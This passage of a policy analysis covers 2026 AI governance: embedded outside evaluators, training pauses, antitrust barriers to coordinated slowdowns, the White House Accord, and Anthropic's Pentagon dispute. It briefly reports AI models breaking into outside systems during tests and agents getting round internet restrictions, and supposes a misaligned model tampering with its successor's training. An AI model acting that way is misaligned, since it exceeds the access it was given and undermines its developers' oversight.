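According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access by 15 October. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Access during training matters because tests of a finished model come too late to catch some problems. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the British evaluator Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training.

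The choice of Accenture drew complaints. Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profit evaluators avoid that conflict but must find funding elsewhere.

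OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint from CNBC).

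On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for what it called a first phase. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of that pledge. By December he thought that none of the labs was giving evaluators the full access of an employee. He suggested in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they withheld it more to protect intellectual property than to hide misconduct.

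That reluctance limits how much evaluators can help with a conditional promise. A rival deciding whether to keep its promise would want to know how much computation the other company was using and for what, but Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it can't publish. An evaluator could still read the records and report only whether the company was within an agreed limit. METR, which now has agreements with both companies, would be an obvious candidate, though it currently has no such limit to check.

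Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators will achieve little if they lack resources or if their findings don't influence the company's decisions. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in saying so, but auditors in other industries have learned the same thing.

### Pauses that no rival had to match

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work in 2026 after their own models had misbehaved, not because of any promise to each other. Each planned to resume when its own safeguards were better.

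| Company | What prompted it | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Models that broke into outside organisations during tests | Outside cyber evaluations, and its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Agents that got round internet restrictions | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, until it had further safeguards |

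In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September entry comes from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The short pauses did no obvious damage to either company. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. But both companies continued other work during the pauses, and nobody knows how much sooner the models would have appeared without them. The pauses also overlapped, so for part of August each company's rival was working at less than full speed too.

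Anthropic's next step was longer, and no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

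Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. Anthropic may recover some of that growth because it is continuing smaller experiments. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last of them on 18 November.

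Anthropic had gone public by then, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, despite the delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay, such as Amodei's remark that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software. That remark coincided with falls in the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday.

The delay is hard to reconcile with the February policy. If the leading developers are only a few months apart, Anthropic could probably have argued that it had no "significant lead" and carried on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei went further than the policy, writing that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe it could build AI safely, "we would stop", with no mention of a lead. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would know it had reached that point.

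Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Rivals can't count on an experiment continuing, and he has not offered to extend it by a fixed amount if they join. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. If he said yes, his objection would become a condition that others could try to meet. Some American legislators want limits without such conditions. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by promoting his bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

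### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a conditional scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers would be told and would pause related work. None would resume until all had adequate precautions. The paper describes four versions of the scheme and names antitrust law, which protects competition, as a particular obstacle. The last column of the table below applies the usual American antitrust rules to each version.

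| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each company | Low, if each decides alone |
| Agreement | A joint promise to pause under stated conditions | High |
| Shared auditor | A joint promise to pause when the auditor fails any model | High, since the rivals still agree with one another |
| Legal duty | A statute | Very low |

The July attack on Hugging Face would have been a natural first test. Under the second or third version, Google and Anthropic might have had to pause alongside OpenAI.

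The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by an American law firm, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of many joint projects. But they condemn some agreements without hearing any justification, including agreements among competitors that do nothing but restrict output. A promise to slow down together could fall into that group, and the firm doubts that any safety argument would then save it. Joint limits on training compute, or on using AI to improve AI, raise similar problems. Competitors face less legal risk if they fund safety research together and each sets its own timetable. Embedded evaluators carry even less risk, because each company can let them in without its rivals' agreement.

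Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust danger is. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the companies had weakened their legal position with their own statements. He said that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, so the companies should have proposed joint safety procedures and let any delay follow from them. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replied that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law already protects restraints that are a necessary part of a legitimate joint project.

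A group of subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued on 18 September. They claim that the chief executives' public replies to Amodei six days earlier were part of an illegal agreement that will give customers less for their money. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. If the plaintiffs are right, companies cannot legally slow down together, which might reduce the risk, and can only do so alone, which hurts a company most.

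An older antitrust case suggests why developers avoid publicly promising restraint on the condition that rivals do the same. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors the terms on which his company would end a price war with the other publisher. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006. The case concerned prices rather than safety, but a company's lawyers would notice its resemblance to a conditional promise to restrain AI development.

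Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman didn't think the companies needed to wait for one. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, since both could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, who objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

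The companies still asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption by early October, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

Even a friendlier administration could offer companies only limited protection by itself. The Justice Department can send companies a letter saying that it does not intend to challenge their plan, but customers and state governments could still sue. The department and the FTC have also asked for views on new guidance for competitors that work together. The International Center for Law & Economics urged them to restore a presumption that such projects are lawful if the participants hold no more than 20% of the market, or 25% for research. The leading AI developers would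 almost certainly exceed both figures. If participants notify the government, an existing law on joint research reduces the damages they might have to pay, but Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial.

Congress could exempt a defined agreement from the Sherman Act. That would remove the legal risk but wouldn't make anyone join, so the companies would still have to solve the problem in the payoff table. A law that imposed the same limit on all of them would address both problems, because a company that obeys a statute has made no deal with its rivals and knows that they must obey it too.

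Amodei's proposal shows how much difference this might make. Anthropic is testing a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to help improve the next one, except in safety work. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as his company has been willing to try alone.

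## What governments and developers can hold each other to

In most of their dealings with AI developers, governments have the authority but lack information that the developers have. Congress could impose Amodei's waiting period on every American developer, for example, but officials would then have to find out when a company had a model that advanced the frontier and what it was using that model for, both of which the company would already know.

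### Who is stronger in which matter

A government can pass a law, fine a company, refuse to buy from it and tell others not to. It can also easily reverse its own policies. In October 2023 President Biden signed *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

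Developers are in a stronger position than governments to judge what a model can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework on these grounds. There are no agreed tests for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and the framework would have a government testing centre develop them later, together with the firms whose models it tests.

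A developer can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI law, then said days later that it had no plans to leave. The threat is weak because the EU's rules apply to any company that sells there, wherever it is based. Lobbying works better. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed.

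Either the government or the developers could be the stronger party on the pace of development. A legislature could set a limit, but until one does, the companies decide. A developer is weak on the state's own use of AI once it has handed over the model, because it may not be able to see what officials do with it. But it can sue its own government and sometimes wins, whereas the non-nuclear states never found a court that would rule on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

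### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The table follows the summary in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, and adds what an outsider could check.

| Clause | What the companies would do | What an outsider could check |
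|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they don't hack into systems | Whether a break-in has become public |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix problems | Whether the team exists |
| External auditor | Let an independent assessor test the controls | Whether the company has hired one |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reports | Who sits on the committee |
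| Meetings | Meet regularly to agree standards | Whether they meet and what they publish |
| Legislation | Consider, over time, whether these steps should become law | Nothing |

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official objects to the accord's wording. The official negotiated for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, whose agreements with companies must by law be verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers of control. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment phrased that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet.

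This is slightly unfair to the companies, which did make a promise. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* also quotes them calling the controls and audits critical and adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the promise has no date, measure of success or penalty. It is a good-faith clause, and weaker than Article VI, which is at least part of a binding treaty.

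The promise about hacking is the most demanding. On a literal reading, a company breaks it whenever one of its models gets into a system it shouldn't, as models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had done earlier that year. But the accord has no clause on what happens the next time, and none that limits what a company may train or release, so it requires no restraint in development.

Auditing is also a weak point. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can choose its own assessor and decide how much to show it. The regular meetings, which are the only thing the companies said they "will" do, might produce a shared standard. But Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and the government offered no protection from lawsuits.

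The government promised the companies nothing in writing in return, but it seems to have held back from regulating them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House could not fully guarantee this restraint, however. Crowell & Moring describe state attorneys general, federal regulators, congressional committees and private plaintiffs investigating or suing AI developers more aggressively.

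On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around early February 2027. OpenAI cited the accord when it signed up its outside assessors in November. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would write many of the accord's principles into law, although Trump opposes controls on AI.

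The administration has a second voluntary arrangement with developers. In June, Trump ordered a scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before their release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met the leading companies about the scheme in August but kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers. This arrangement is even harder to judge from outside than the first, because outsiders can't tell whether either side is keeping the terms unless one of them publishes them.

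### How companies kept their earlier promises

The accord resembles commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple the following year. They made eight promises, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

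In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used a detailed rubric based on the eight promises to score all sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

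A company that scored zero may still have acted. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so the low score partly measures secrecy. The high scores are ambiguous too. OpenAI had published a long safety report on GPT-4 months before it signed, and it might have kept publishing such reports without any promise to the White House. Downs and his colleagues would want to know how much the companies did because of their promises, and a score based on disclosures can't show that.

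The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more ambitious than the White House Accord, which had no promise of restraint. Sixteen companies signed at first, including one from China, and others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy" the model.

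Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve of the resulting documents in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all of them would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to specify which model capabilities would make them pause development, although that was the point of the Seoul promise. The criteria required much more than the Seoul text did, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, but the results suggest that companies leave themselves a lot of discretion when they write their own limits.

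The clearest dispute over a breach concerned Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this, and there was little anyone could do beyond writing such a letter.

Anthropic's "significant lead" condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which has no exception for close races. But the text does not give governments a right to object.

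### What binding rules add

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model, and order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

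California's main law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it lets the attorney general fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework. This in effect turns voluntary pledge and review into a legal duty, but the company still writes the pledge and can weaken it later if it publishes and explains the change.

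| Commitment | Who can enforce it | What a breach can cost | How the terms change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Nobody | Reputation | Each company revises its own framework |
| White House Accord | Nobody | Reputation | The companies meet to agree standards |
| California's frontier AI law | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | A state agency recommends updates every year from 2027 |
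| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | The Commission can change the compute threshold; it reviews the whole act every four years |

For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's $1 million maximum for a single violation. A developer in a close race might willingly pay $1 million to release early, but it could not easily accept losing the European market.

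The voluntary promises carry a little legal risk. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so the Federal Trade Commission could in principle act against a developer that advertised a safeguard it did not have. Shareholders can sue a listed company such as Anthropic over false statements. But a lawyer would find it much easier to build a case on a factual claim such as "we have done this" than on an opinion such as "we believe each company should".

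According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois now requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. If that process works, a company could no longer satisfy everyone by hiring a friendly auditor.

The European Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold by itself unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. This procedure is much like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, and the nuclear treaty has no equivalent. European governments have bound developers quite tightly, but the act leaves out their own armed forces by exempting AI used exclusively for military purposes.

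### A promise to bind a company's rivals

A developer that accepts limits would most like its government to promise that rivals will face the same ones. That promise could be worth more than any from the rivals themselves. In the invented game between two developers, each got 9 if both slowed and 5 if both raced, and one that slowed alone got 2. Without outside checks, a developer had to be 75% sure that its rival would slow before slowing became the better choice.

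Now suppose that the government will bind the rival only if the developer accepts limits too. Refusing leads to a race, which is worth 5 to the developer. If *q* is the chance that the government delivers, accepting is worth 9*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is more than 5 when *q* is above about 43%. If the developers cared less about safety, so that slowing together was worth only 7 instead of 9, *q* would have to be above 60%. In the earlier case, without the government's promise, no amount of confidence in the rival was enough at that lower value.

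No government seems to have made this promise to a frontier developer. The EU's rules bind American and Chinese companies as well as European ones, but the EU imposed them without asking any company for restraint in exchange, and they don't limit the pace of development. American chip controls hold back Chinese developers, but American developers gave up nothing to get them. The signatories of the White House Accord were told only that legislation "may make sense" one day.

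A president could not deliver much more alone. Only Congress can pass the law that would bind American rivals, and a later Congress can repeal it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which many developers wanted, but he cannot abolish those laws himself. The Executive Office of the President's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a proposal that Congress has not enacted. A government can keep foreign rivals' products out of its market and deny them chips, but it can't stop them from training models at home.

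A company whose government broke such a promise might win damages. In the 1980s American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished the rules in 1989, and regulators seized some of the banks when they then fell short of their capital requirements. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, but the banks never got the accounting rules back, and most spent years in court. A developer relying on a speech or a one-page accord, rather than a contract, would probably have no claim, and damages several years later would not restore its position against competitors.

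A developer would do better if its own limits ended when its rivals' limits ended. If that raised its payoff from 2 to 4 when the government failed to deliver, the confidence in the government it needed to accept limits would fall from 43% to 20%, or from 60% to 33% if it cared less about safety. Congress could write such a condition into a law. But if the condition covered foreign rivals, a Chinese company could free all American developers from their limits by breaking its own.

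### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had agreed to written terms with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Their dispute over those terms is the best recent test of what a developer can do when the state wants to change an agreement. Most of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

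The Pentagon had used a special version of Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025, under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so it relied entirely on the contract.

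In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both dangerous to national security and essential to it.

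Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

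Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got two answers.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Declined to suspend it, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
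| View of the motive | Punishment for criticising the government | The law doesn't require a bad motive on Anthropic's part |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. She noted that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and that the government had conceded the model was no riskier than any other AI of its kind.

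The appeals court judges thought the relevant question was what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They accepted that the company might have noble intentions. But because it builds restrictions into its models, they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse a task the military needed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the judges relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates. That is a weak basis if, as Judge Lin found, each new version is a separate model that the Pentagon tests before using.

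The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The government's supporters have a reasonable argument about control, if not about the punishment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. Unlike Amodei, a president who misuses AI can be voted out. But Congress has passed few laws on military AI, so "all lawful uses" allows a great deal.

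Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

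For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but other agencies can use it. Anthropic has said that being designated a supply chain risk could cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it still had a very large stock market listing on 19 November. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He is now one of the four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to work with AI companies, including Anthropic.

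Anthropic kept its promise not to sell Claude for two purposes, but it could not make the government continue buying on those terms. Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on almost everything, agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A developer can therefore limit the state only to the extent that its rivals insist on the same limits.

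Anthropic's best protection may have been that officials still wanted its technology. According to Freedom Bunker, the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding security flaws. Anthropic will lose that leverage if a competitor offers something equally good. The full appeals court could lift the remaining label, but the Pentagon would still be free to buy from someone else.
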